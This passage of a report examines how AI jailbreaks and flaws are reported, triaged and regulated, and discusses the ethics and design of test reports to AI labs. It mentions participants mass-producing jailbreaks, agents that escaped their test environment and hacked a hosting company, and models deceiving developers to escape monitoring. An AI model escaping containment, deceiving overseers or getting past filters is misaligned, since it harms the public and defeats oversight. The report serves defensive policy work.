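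Participants had to show that OLMo's behavior contradicted its model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. Staff from the institute and from UL Research Institutes, a safety organization, judged on site whether each reported flaw was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the model card. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide attempts in which the model had behaved well.

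The judges did quick checks first and reviewed a report fully only if it passed them. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the participant had shown one example of a known problem instead of a systematic failure. Many participants were used to software security, where a single working attack is enough to prove a vulnerability.

To keep participants interested, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants then found that they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the judges stopped making small payments for jailbreaks at the end of the first day. They paid a total of $7,400 from a $10,000 prize fund. One security engineer earned $2,350, nearly a third of that total. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without both the early $50 payments and the later, higher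 standard.

The judges responded to reporters in person, and anyone could see the resulting changes to the model card. One participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false. The institute responded by stating in the model card that the model was not meant for legal advice. The response was quick and well documented, but it left the model unchanged. Many people who ask a chatbot about the law will never read its model card, so an auditor should record changes to documentation separately from changes to the model.

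While processing the reports, the judges also discovered that the organizers had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than intended, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants couldn't see this setting. Similarly, someone who reports a flaw in a commercial chatbot can't tell whether the fault lies in the model, the filter or the connection between them.

McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. The judges also, in effect, ran a help desk, and some reports required expert knowledge, for example to decide whether a chemical formula was dangerous. They probably coped only because the hackers had similar backgrounds and sent similar reports. The public would send a much wider variety. Meta's bounty receives about 50 times as many reports in a year as the judges handled that weekend.

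One of the organizers concluded in *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* that the process "doesn't scale". A single report may require a change to the model, its model card or the tests behind the card's claims, and each company would have to work out which by hand. The organizer proposes a shared list of uses and restrictions, each with its own tests. Developers would choose the ones their models support. This should reduce arguments about what a model is supposed to do, though someone would still have to check the evidence in every report.

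### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that grew out of the comparison of 12 reporting systems, moves some of this work to the start of the process. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and others came from universities, bounty platforms and coordinators. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. Some had trouble with terms such as "real-world incident", so the form now asks whether harm has already occurred.

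Suppose a researcher has found a jailbreak that works on three companies' chatbots. The FLARE-AI form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If she answers yes to the last question, the form directs her to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report. Otherwise, her first two answers determine whether the report is classified as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard.

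Those answers also determine what she sees next. Questions about an attacker's methods appear only if misuse is plausible, and the form displays the usage policies of the products she selects. She must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30. She can answer "unknown" where she lacks technical knowledge. She rates severity separately for individuals and for society, because a small error can do serious damage if it affects millions of people.

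FLARE-AI then produces a report in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so software can interpret it. A developer's system could automatically pick out the model, version and severity, and send the report to the right team. FLARE-AI can also convert the report to the formats that CERT/CC and some incident databases use.

Finally, FLARE-AI suggests recipients, which may include all three developers, CERT/CC and several databases. The researcher can send the report to any of them or download it and handle the disclosure herself. Using FLARE-AI to send it means she doesn't have to fill in a separate form for each organization, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reads the report. FLARE-AI is designed to deliver some reports through companies' official email addresses, where they might get only an automatic response, as Barton-Cooper's did.

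#### Recipients and results so far

Longpre and colleagues write that several organizations that helped design FLARE-AI have committed to connecting to it. In its July 2026 launch article, the MIT AI Risk Initiative called the tool a demo that delivered reports only to "a few organizations", which it didn't name. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* identifies one connection, to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to manage its cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but advising doesn't commit them to answering reports.

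When a report arrives through VINCE, CERT/CC reviews it with the AI Security Incident Response Team at its parent institute. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also publish a vulnerability note and assign a CVE number, which would give some AI flaws a public record they now lack.

FLARE-AI's developers have published no figures on how many people have used it or how recipients responded. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates and triage to future research. Response times may also be hard to measure because FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports. This protects reporters and gives attackers less to steal, but it means nobody automatically has a complete list of what FLARE-AI sent. Each report already has its own identifier, so the developers could log identifiers, recipients and dates without storing the flaws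 themselves.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to accept jailbreaks year-round from anyone whose identity it has checked, and to grade them against a rubric written with input from all the leading developers. The organization would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government agencies at the same time, under an embargo long enough to allow a fix.

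After the embargo, the clearinghouse would help the researcher publish her work and would pay her a bounty from a fund supplied by the developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how severe they were and how long each developer took to fix them. Because everyone would use the same severity scale, readers could compare developers much more fairly than they can with today's bounties.

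Some parts of this system already exist. CERT/CC handles embargoes, Anthropic and its partners have published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have agreed to share information. Federal initiatives have called for a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to Carnegie Mellon University. No organization yet combines these functions and publishes fix times for jailbreaks.

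#### A store of dangerous findings

A clearinghouse would be an obvious target for thieves because it would hold working jailbreaks for many models, possibly with the weapons advice they produced. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for any central collection of flaws. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by storing dates and grades separately from prompts and answers, since nobody needs a prompt to calculate how long a fix took. But its graders would need the prompts, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to host shared data for training safety filters. It would be safer to leave hosting the training data to the developers, which already hold such data.

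An embargo protects the public only while nobody else knows about the flaw. In a discussion of software flaws found with AI, Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups were finding the same flaw within a single embargo period. Stanley (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the large open-source projects he coordinates were struggling to handle so many reports in private. Several people may also find the same jailbreak during an embargo, since many people attack the same few models. A clearinghouse would at least notice when two people independently reported the same jailbreak, and could then shorten the embargo.

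#### Cooperation and liability

The developers would fund the bounties, help write the rubric and make all the fixes, so a company that disliked its grades could threaten to withdraw. A coordinator can record, as CERT/CC does, that it notified a company, even if the company doesn't cooperate. But the coordinator has less power to force a fix, because developers know that a responsible coordinator won't publish a jailbreak for biological weapons.

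The clearinghouse could instead disclose only that a company had known about a severe jailbreak for 90 days and hadn't confirmed a fix. Customers and regulators would learn a good deal from this, and it would reveal little to attackers, who probably already assume that some jailbreak works.

That record could also be used against the company in court. If developers leave reports unanswered because they fear creating evidence of negligence, they may refuse to join a system that creates that evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, then retreated after a public backlash. But once a third party has recorded when it notified a company, ignoring the report no longer helps the company deny that it knew. A clearinghouse would therefore make silence less attractive to the developers it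 can reach, but reluctant developers would probably take part only if the law required it.

### Incident reports required by law

Governments have started to require reports of incidents, but not of jailbreaks. The table compares the main rules in California and the European Union (EU).

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Can the public report? | What officials publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes | Yearly anonymized summary |
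| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Usually 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents | Only by complaining that someone broke the Act | No individual reports required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | No equivalent route | No individual reports required |
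| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | 24 hours for a first warning; 72 hours for more detail | Yes, voluntarily | Some vulnerabilities after a fix |

#### California

Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, the deadlines for reporting an incident run from the day the developer discovers it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A company that doesn't read its incoming email might therefore discover an incident late and still report it on time. If an outsider had described the incident in an earlier email, the date of that email would be useful evidence of when the company should have known.

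The law covers "critical safety incidents." According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), these include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury from the theft of a model or loss of control over one. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A working jailbreak that has hurt nobody will rarely qualify.

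Some serious failures fall below SB 53's reporting threshold. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state said the incident didn't have to be reported, according to Pho (2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A low number of reports under SB 53 would therefore be poor evidence that models had been behaving safely.

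*CA SB53* requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and lets members of the public report them too. It exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so journalists can't get them through a records request. Starting in 2027, the office must send the governor and legislature a yearly summary without company names.

Californian officials may soon have more to report, because the state released recommendations in November 2026 to expand incident reporting, though these aren't yet law (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says California will need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

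New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred.

#### The European Union

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. These incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules, and Article 73 can have little effect until those rules apply.

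Article 55 matters more for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because it covers the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, it has required developers to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Neither article requires a developer to report a jailbreak that hasn't led to a serious incident.

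The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* notes that reporting duties could begin in September 2026, 21 months after the Act entered into force, and that manufacturers must have a disclosure policy by December 2027. The reporting requirement could apply to a security bug in a chatbot's desktop app, but a jailbreak that only changes what a hosted model says may not count as a vulnerability under the Act.

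### Finding incidents that companies didn't report

California takes incident reports from both developers and the public, so officials can use the public's reports to check whether developers comply. If the public reports an incident and the developer doesn't, officials can ask the developer when it found out and why it didn't report. Some of these public reports will turn out to be false or describe incidents below the reporting threshold, but in other cases the developer's failure to report may be a violation.

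Officials can also estimate how many incidents nobody reported, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose companies report 20 incidents and the public reports 15, with ten on both lists. Companies then reported two-thirds of the incidents the public reported. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the true total would be about 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five incidents would be missing from both.

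This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. They probably aren't, because both the company and the public are more likely to report a dramatic incident than a minor one. The true number of missing incidents would then be higher than five. The method also works badly with only a few reports, and California is likely to receive only a few as long as most incidents must involve death, injury or catastrophe to qualify.

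Only the Office of Emergency Services can see both the companies' reports and the public's. Outsiders could compare its yearly summary with public collections such as the AI Incident Database, but without company names they would struggle to match individual cases. The office could solve this by publishing each year how many incidents only companies reported, how many only the public reported, and how many both reported. It would also need to account for any reports that go elsewhere, because the California Legislature allowed it to recognize equivalent federal rules even if they don't require a report to California. An incident that a company had properly reported to the federal government could then look unreported in the office's records.

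## The ethics of sending test reports

Records kept by coordinators and governments don't yet cover most jailbreak reports, so an auditor may still want to send test reports. These take up the time of people who never agreed to join a study, and some designs also deceive them. Two academic teams had to apologize after complaints about deceptive tests. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the developers of Linux, and they later withdrew their paper. In 2021, a team from Princeton and Radboud universities emailed websites under invented names to ask about privacy rights, and it later deleted its data.

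### Flawed patches for Linux

People improve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, by emailing small code changes known as patches. Experienced developers called maintainers review each patch before adding it. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether a malicious contributor could hide a vulnerability in a patch that seemed to fix something. They called such patches "hypocrite commits".

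Wu and Lu (2020) describe their procedure in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They chose three places in the kernel where the code was one condition short of being vulnerable. They also found three real minor bugs and wrote a short fix for each that would supply the missing condition. They emailed the fixes anonymously. Once a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they would immediately point out the new bug, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and send a correct one. None of the flawed patches entered the kernel.

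The precautions protected Linux users but not the maintainers, who spent time reviewing patches that the senders knew to be bad. Wu and Lu admitted that the work "wasted their precious time". They had not consulted the university's ethics board beforehand because they thought they were studying a process, not people. After an outcry over the paper's abstract in November 2020, they applied to the board, which decided that the work was not human subjects research. The security conference that had accepted the paper kept it in the program because of that decision. The organizers later concluded that the board had received too little detail about the experiment (IEEE S&P, 2021).

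Most of the harm came eight months after the experiment. In April 2021 another University of Minnesota developer submitted a buggy patch that came from an experimental bug-finding tool, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. It was an honest mistake, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of Linux, suspected another experiment. "What am I supposed to think of such a thing?" he asked in an email that AskWoody's *Linux banned University of Minnesota for sending buggy patches* reproduces. He banned the whole university from contributing.

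Linux developers then rechecked 435 earlier contributions associated with the university. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, they found that 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing. A comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) puts the number of reviewers at 85. A handful of deceptive emails had led the developers to suspect hundreds of honest contributions. Pavel Machek (2021), a kernel developer, pointed out that nobody at Minnesota had deceived anyone in 2021 and asked his colleagues, "Do we owe them apology, too?"

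The experiment also produced little evidence. The conference organizers traced five patches to the researchers' two anonymous accounts. One was unrelated to the study and another was valid. Maintainers rejected the three buggy ones, though not necessarily because of the bugs. This is hard to reconcile with Wu and Lu's version of events, which implies that maintainers had approved all three before the researchers intervened. IEEE S&P called the paper's description ambiguous and in places misleading, and suggested that an experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much less harmful.

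The recheck arguably revealed more about code review than the experiment did. Developers found 39 contributions that needed fixing and another 25 that later changes had already fixed, so about 15% of the university's accepted contributions had needed correction. They learned this without deceiving any maintainers. Neither the recheck nor the experiment's three rejected patches show how well maintainers detect deliberate sabotage.

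In the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), published in April, the researchers wrote that they hadn't asked the maintainers for permission because maintainers who had been asked "would be on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". They now accepted that making the community a subject of research without its knowledge had been hurtful. Kees Cook (2021), a kernel developer, thanked them for a further apology in May.

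### Emails from invented people

The second study concerned two privacy laws, the European Union's GDPR and California's CCPA, which let people ask what data an organization holds about them. Jonathan Mayer and Ross Teixeira of Princeton and Gunes Acar of Radboud studied how websites handle such requests. Princeton University's *Princeton-Radboud Study on Privacy Law Implementation* (2021) describes their method. An automated system took websites from a list of popular ones and looked for a privacy contact. If it rated an address as fairly likely to be correct, it sent a message describing the study. If it rated the address as even more likely to be correct, it sent one or several emails that posed as inquiries from real users. The team compared this to using secret shoppers and hoped that the screening would spare organizations with little capacity to respond.

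One email went to the owner of a hobby website that ranked about 350,000th on the list. The sender asked about the site's compliance with the CCPA and requested a reply within 45 days, "as required by Section 1798.130 of the California Civil Code". In *Dealing with Princeton's flawed privacy research*, the owner recalls thinking that this sounded like someone gathering information before a lawsuit. The owner later learned that the sender was fake, but wrote that the email had caused real stress.

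Several other recipients consulted outside lawyers, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* (2021), although the law firm calls this evidence anecdotal and nobody seems to have added up the cost. Jeff Kosseff, a cybersecurity law professor at the US Naval Academy, said that even he would have needed to do some research to answer the questions. In posts quoted by MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*, he wrote that many businesses would have to pay a lawyer without knowing that they were in a study.

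Unlike the Minnesota researchers, the Princeton team had described its methods to its ethics board in advance. The board reached the same conclusion as Minnesota's, that this was not human subjects research. The team explained that it was studying websites' policies and wasn't asking for personal information. That may be correct under the rules, but a person still has to read each email and may worry about being sued. On a small site, the person who answers privacy questions may also be the only programmer. At an AI company, the equivalent person is the triage engineer who reads a report about weapons advice.

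The team stopped sending emails on December 15, 2021. Mayer apologized three days later on Princeton University's page about the study, saying he was dismayed that recipients had taken the messages for legal threats or security risks. He still planned to publish the results, but within days he agreed to delete every response and tell recipients to ignore the emails.

The hobbyist suspected that the data were worthless anyway, because many organizations had probably written a privacy policy only after the email arrived. Unannounced tests are meant to capture ordinary behavior, but people who expect to be sued act differently. An AI developer that received an alarming fake report might hand it to its lawyers, and the auditor would learn nothing about its triage team.

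Mishcon de Reya also worried that if people get used to hearing that a strange privacy request was only research, they may start to ignore real ones. Nobody has measured this effect, but the Linux developers' suspicion of honest patches suggests it is real. It would do more damage in a channel for reporting dangerous jailbreaks, where a single ignored message might matter a great deal.

Later privacy studies show that researchers can avoid most of these problems. For *Lessons in VCR Repair* (2023), real Californians who wanted to know what companies held about them made requests they were legally entitled to make. The researchers spent over a year on the ethics. They asked no legal questions and avoided wording that could read as a threat. For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), the lead researcher used their own name to send requests to data brokers, which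 are companies that collect and sell personal data.

*Let My Data Go* (2026) returned to invented identities and used two, on the grounds that using real people would have been ethically problematic or would have revealed the purpose of the requests. This argument has some force when the recipient trades in personal data. It is much weaker for jailbreak reports, because a reporter needn't share anything more private than a name and an email address. If the auditor is too well known to get ordinary treatment, a colleague can report the flaw instead.

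### The burden of false and AI-written reports

AI has made the inboxes that receive test reports much busier. The best-documented case is curl, a networking tool used by billions of devices. About 15% of the security reports it received were traditionally valid, but only 5% were in 2025, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). The maintainers therefore had to read about 20 reports to find a valid one, up from about seven, while the number of reports reached a record.

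LWN, a Linux news site, describes several remedies that curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, tried before giving up on the bounty. He added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Shaming people in public helped a little. In January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports, but people kept sending just as many.

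Several other programs changed their rules that spring:

- The Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne program for open-source software, paused submissions at the end of March. Node.js still accepts reports but can no longer pay for them without the program's money, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts*.
- Google stopped accepting AI-generated submissions to its open-source bounty in March. In May it also reworked its Android and Chrome bounties to reward quality over volume (ThaiCERT, 2026).
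- Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments. It now treats reports as spam if the sender hasn't put in the effort to verify them by hand (heise, *Due to AI*).

Both false and accurate reports can burden maintainers. HackerOne said that people were finding flaws in open-source software faster than maintainers could fix them. Stenberg reported that by October 2026, invented findings had largely disappeared from curl's inbox, but accurate AI-assisted reports were arriving in large numbers and often ran to hundreds of repetitive lines (Baltes et al., 2026, *AI Slop and the Software Commons*).

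*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports figures consistent with that change. Among 120,918 bug reports to 101 open-source projects, the share that involved AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Maintainers also confirmed a growing share of the AI-involved reports, up about five percentage points a quarter. But they still rejected 24% of the AI-generated material meant to reproduce a bug, compared with 5% of other such material.

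AI developers can afford more triage staff than a volunteer project can, so an auditor who wastes an hour of their staff's time does less harm. Even so, a genuine report may wait longer while staff handle the test.

The volume of AI-generated reports also makes silence harder to interpret. In a mailing-list exchange with a company called ROI AI (2026), Jacob Bachmeyer wrote that many projects now discard AI-generated reports and that most maintainers have probably stopped telling senders when a report is invalid. An auditor who gets no reply may have found a neglected inbox, or a maintainer may have discarded her report because it looked AI-generated.

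### Four kinds of seeded report

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines*, written after the Minnesota affair, developers have agreed to receive "good faith contributions" but not intentionally flawed patches or misleading information. The same distinction works well for reporting channels. A company that invites reports has asked to hear about real flaws, whatever the sender's other motives, but not invented ones.

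| Content of the report | Deception | Staff time | Risk to the public | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new real flaw | None about the flaw | Often hours, but useful | High if the flaw is serious and nobody acts | Every stage an outsider can observe, including repair |
| A known real flaw | None if the auditor says it is known | Usually less, unless the company has missed it | Low | Replies, and whether old flaws still work |
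| A harmless message labeled as a test | None | Minutes | Almost none | Whether a person reads the inbox |
| An invented flaw | About the flaw, and often the sender | Often hours, all wasted | Moderate, through delay and lost trust | Whether staff reject a false report |

Reports of new flaws give the company something in return for its time. Following their own advice on verification, Liu and colleagues sent maintainers 53 reports of bugs found by AI, and the maintainers accepted 37. They had definitively rejected only two of the other 16 when the team wrote its paper.

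Testing a channel with a new flaw can also leave people at risk, a problem that the other kinds of report avoid. Suppose an auditor sends a serious jailbreak to an address that she suspects nobody reads, then waits 60 days for a reply. If she is right, users and the public remain exposed for 60 days so that she can record that nobody replied. She should decide in advance when to try another route, perhaps after a week without a reply, or sooner if the flaw is severe. She won't learn whether the company would have answered later, but she can still record that it hadn't answered before she switched.

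Known flaws are easier to obtain, and they matter because old jailbreaks can keep working for months. But companies may receive many reports of the same flaw. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said that duplicate AI-generated reports had made the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to an article cited in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026). An auditor can reduce the burden by saying at the top of the report that the flaw is public and linking to the original account.

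A labeled test message causes the least trouble but gives the auditor the least information. As with Jones's messages in 2024, a prompt reply would show only that somebody had read it. A lack of reply is more informative, although staff with a long queue could reasonably leave a labeled test until last.

Reports of invented flaws are the hardest to justify. An engineer may spend a day trying to reproduce a flaw that doesn't exist, and the auditor has the weakest legal protection. Unlike the other three kinds of test report, they could show whether staff mistakenly accept false reports. But companies already receive plenty of false reports, so a company can have an independent expert check a sample of its past decisions instead.

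### Whether to warn the company

The case for unannounced tests rests on the Minnesota researchers' point about maintainers being on the lookout. A developer that knows when a test is coming can assign its best engineer to the inbox that day. Genuine reporters don't give notice, and the public needs to know how the company treats them. For *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), researchers wrote to website owners about legal problems on their sites and didn't mention the study in their first two messages, for much the same reason. *Lessons in VCR Repair* adds that the public's interest in knowing whether companies respect people's rights outweighs the burden of answering a few requests. A similar argument applies to companies that have publicly promised to listen to outsiders.

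The first objection to sending test reports is that the recipients haven't consented. Mike Dolan of the Linux Foundation wrote that kernel developers "are not test subjects", according to TechRadar's *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel*. René Mayrhofer, one of four security specialists who had complained to the conference, argued in the discussion on LWN that wasted time is a harm, and that academic researchers need people's informed consent except in rare cases where the public interest is overriding and an independent committee closely supervises the work. Another commenter thought it absurd to compare a bad patch with the medical experiments that led to modern research ethics. He said his employer regularly sent staff fake phishing emails, which he found annoying but nowhere near as serious as drugging people without their consent. A third replied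 that someone senior would have authorized those emails, but nobody had authorized the Linux patches.

An auditor can surprise a company without deceiving it, though both sides tend to treat the two as the same thing. She can report a real flaw in her own name without announcing that she will time the response. The engineer who opens the report does the same work she would have done for any other reporter, and the company learns about a real problem. An honest report like this hardly needs an excuse, though research would be a poor one for lying to the engineer.

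That wouldn't satisfy the Linux community, whose guidelines require explicit agreement to any active research on developers' behavior. The rule suits a project whose contributors answer strangers in public under their own names. It is less suitable for a company, which could escape scrutiny of its public promises by refusing to agree. A fair compromise would be to require permission for studying individual employees' conduct, but not the company's.

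### Safeguards

#### Consent from management

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of phishing training, shows how a deceptive test can be run with a company's agreement. The researchers sent employees simulated phishing emails without asking each person for consent. The employees already knew that their company might send such emails, and those who failed faced no consequences beyond possible training.

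An AI developer could similarly agree to receive a few test reports sometime in the next year. One executive would know the details, and the triage staff would know only that tests sometimes happen. The executive might still warn the staff, and companies that expected to do badly would probably refuse to take part. An auditor could publish the names of those that refused and send them only reports of real flaws.

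#### Limits on volume

*Let My Data Go* contacted each data broker at most twice, once for each type of request. *Consumer Beware!* avoided writing again to brokers that had registered more than once. For jailbreak reports, staff hours are a better limit than the number of messages. Twenty reports that take three hours each would use 60 hours, while 20 labeled tests that take five minutes each would use less than two.

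A small pilot also helps. If the Princeton team had sent its emails to ten websites and then told the owners about the study, it would probably have learned that they feared lawsuits before it wrote to everyone else.

#### Debriefing

*Empirically Studying Research Ethics with Interface Designs for Debriefing Online Field Experiments* (Zong, 2018) calls debriefing essential when researchers haven't obtained consent. The Minnesota researchers say they told maintainers about the bugs immediately, but IEEE S&P criticized them for failing to debrief the people involved about the study. The phishing researchers sent every participant a full explanation and gave them 60 days to opt out. The researchers in the website notification study also debriefed everyone they had contacted, and removed four owners who asked to be removed.

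A company shouldn't be able to withdraw its response times from the audit, because the worst performers have the strongest reason to do so. An employee should still be able to have her own words removed. The auditor can wait until the last report is closed before telling companies that the reports were tests, so that one company doesn't warn the others, but she should set a final date for telling them and keep to it.

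#### Protecting staff

The auditor rarely needs employees' names. She can record when a reply came, whether a person wrote it and what it promised. In a team of three, even "the engineer who rejected the report" may identify someone, so publishing results for the company as a whole is safer. Before a test that management has approved, she should also get a written promise that nobody will be punished for a mistake.

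This protection can make a study harder to check. The Minnesota team at first withheld its three flawed patches because anyone could have used them to find the maintainers who had replied on a public list. An auditor could avoid the problem by giving the full correspondence to an independent reviewer in confidence.

#### Ethics review

University ethics boards decided that the Linux, Princeton and X studies, and all three later privacy studies, were not human subjects research. The boards were applying the rules' definition of a human subject, so their decisions are little evidence of whether the studies could hurt anyone. IEEE S&P acknowledged that a board's approval doesn't always settle whether computer security research is ethical, and set up a committee that can reject papers on ethical grounds. This may discourage bad study designs, but the committee sees a paper only after the researchers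 have sent their messages.

Michael Oakes, then the University of Minnesota's incoming interim head of research, thought that the computer science department should oversee such work and agreed that the team should have asked Linux for permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021). Reviewers should read the exact messages, with help from someone who has handled such messages at work. A person who runs a small website, for example, would probably have noticed the line about the California Civil Code.

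#### Dangerous content

A jailbreak report can contain instructions that nobody should send by ordinary email. The auditor should choose flaws whose output is harmless and redact any harmful details, as Barton-Cooper did with his screenshots. She should encrypt prompts and outputs, store them separately from the response times, and delete them when she no longer needs them to retest the model. If she comes across a jailbreak that gives real help with a weapon, she should remove it from the study and report it through every channel available to her.

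## How to design a field audit of AI labs

An auditor can treat staff considerately and still learn nothing if she sends too few reports or compares the wrong ones. Economists who study hiring discrimination face a similar problem, because employers rarely explain why they ignored an application. These economists use correspondence studies, which compare the responses that matched messages receive.

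### The résumé experiment

British researchers were testing employers with matched written applications by 1970. In the best-known study of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They usually sent each employer two strong résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington.

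Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. On average, applicants with white-sounding names therefore had to answer about 10 ads to get one callback, while those with Black-sounding names had to answer about 15. With 2,435 résumés in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 studies.

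Earlier American researchers had sent pairs of actors to job interviews. No two actors are identical, and these actors knew the study's purpose, so they may have behaved in ways that produced the expected result. Some of the British studies gave minority applicants a different education from other applicants, which could also explain a difference in responses. Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided these problems by randomly assigning names to résumés.

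Their method has limits that would also apply to an audit of AI labs. A callback is only a step toward a job, just as an acknowledgment is only a step toward a fix. Testing newspaper ads misses people who find work through friends, and testing public reporting channels would miss people who know someone at the lab. In 83% of cases the employer called nobody back, so those cases can't show whether the employer discriminates. Nor could an audit show whether a lab favors some reporters if the lab ignores every report or answers every one.

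### Reports sent to website owners

Computer scientists have run similar experiments with reports of real flaws. *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) describes one by a different team from the one that tested X. The researchers wrote to thousands of network operators who had left industrial control systems open to the internet, had misconfigured their firewalls, or were running servers that attackers were using to flood other sites with traffic. They randomly varied whom they contacted and how much detail they gave.

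Detailed emails sent directly to the operator worked best. *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (Li, 2019) reports that two days after the firewall notices, 9.8% of the operators who got such an email had fixed at least one machine. That compares with 3.1% when the researchers wrote to national computer emergency response teams instead, and 1.4% when they asked the American one, US-CERT, to pass the reports on. Operators in the US-CERT group did no better than those nobody had contacted, and the researchers suspect that US-CERT never forwarded the reports. An auditor who reports through a coordinator is therefore testing the coordinator as well as the lab.

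After two weeks, operators who got the detailed email were 2.4 times as likely as the control group to have fixed a firewall, and three times as likely to have secured a control system. But even in the best group, no more than 18% had acted. Short messages did somewhat worse than detailed ones at first, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Translating the firewall notices into German or Dutch seemed to reduce repairs, perhaps because some recipients mistook a translated message from an American university for phishing. A second notice a month later had no effect.

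No version of the message measurably increased repairs to the servers that attackers were using, but 15 of the 23 people who replied about those servers said they were taking action. An auditor who counted only replies would have thought the notices had worked. She would also have needed to read the replies carefully, because 77% of the 685 emails returned across the three campaigns were automatic and another 9% were delivery failures.

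#### Repairs that nobody prompted

Two further experiments, both by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, concerned websites. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) covered 44,790 sites. Most had known flaws in WordPress, a program for running websites, and 925 popular sites had new flaws that let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. The researchers randomly assigned each site to one of four reporting channels or a control group. *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018) tested six versions of an email on more than 24,000 sites with WordPress flaws or exposed code repositories.

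| Flaw | Fixed after a report | Fixed without a report |
|---|---|---|
| WordPress, 2016 | 25.1–26.5% | 23.3% |
| New browser flaws, 2016 | 8.6–16.8% | 2.2% |
| Exposed code repositories, 2018 | 20.4–25.8% | 13.0% |
| WordPress, 2018 | 15.8–17.7% | 14.2% |

Without a control group, the 2016 team might have credited its reports with fixing about 26% of the WordPress sites, when the reports raised the fix rate by only about 2.5 percentage points. Many owners had updated their software anyway. No existing update fixed the new browser flaws, so few disappeared unless someone reported them. Jailbreaks can also disappear without a report when a lab updates its model.

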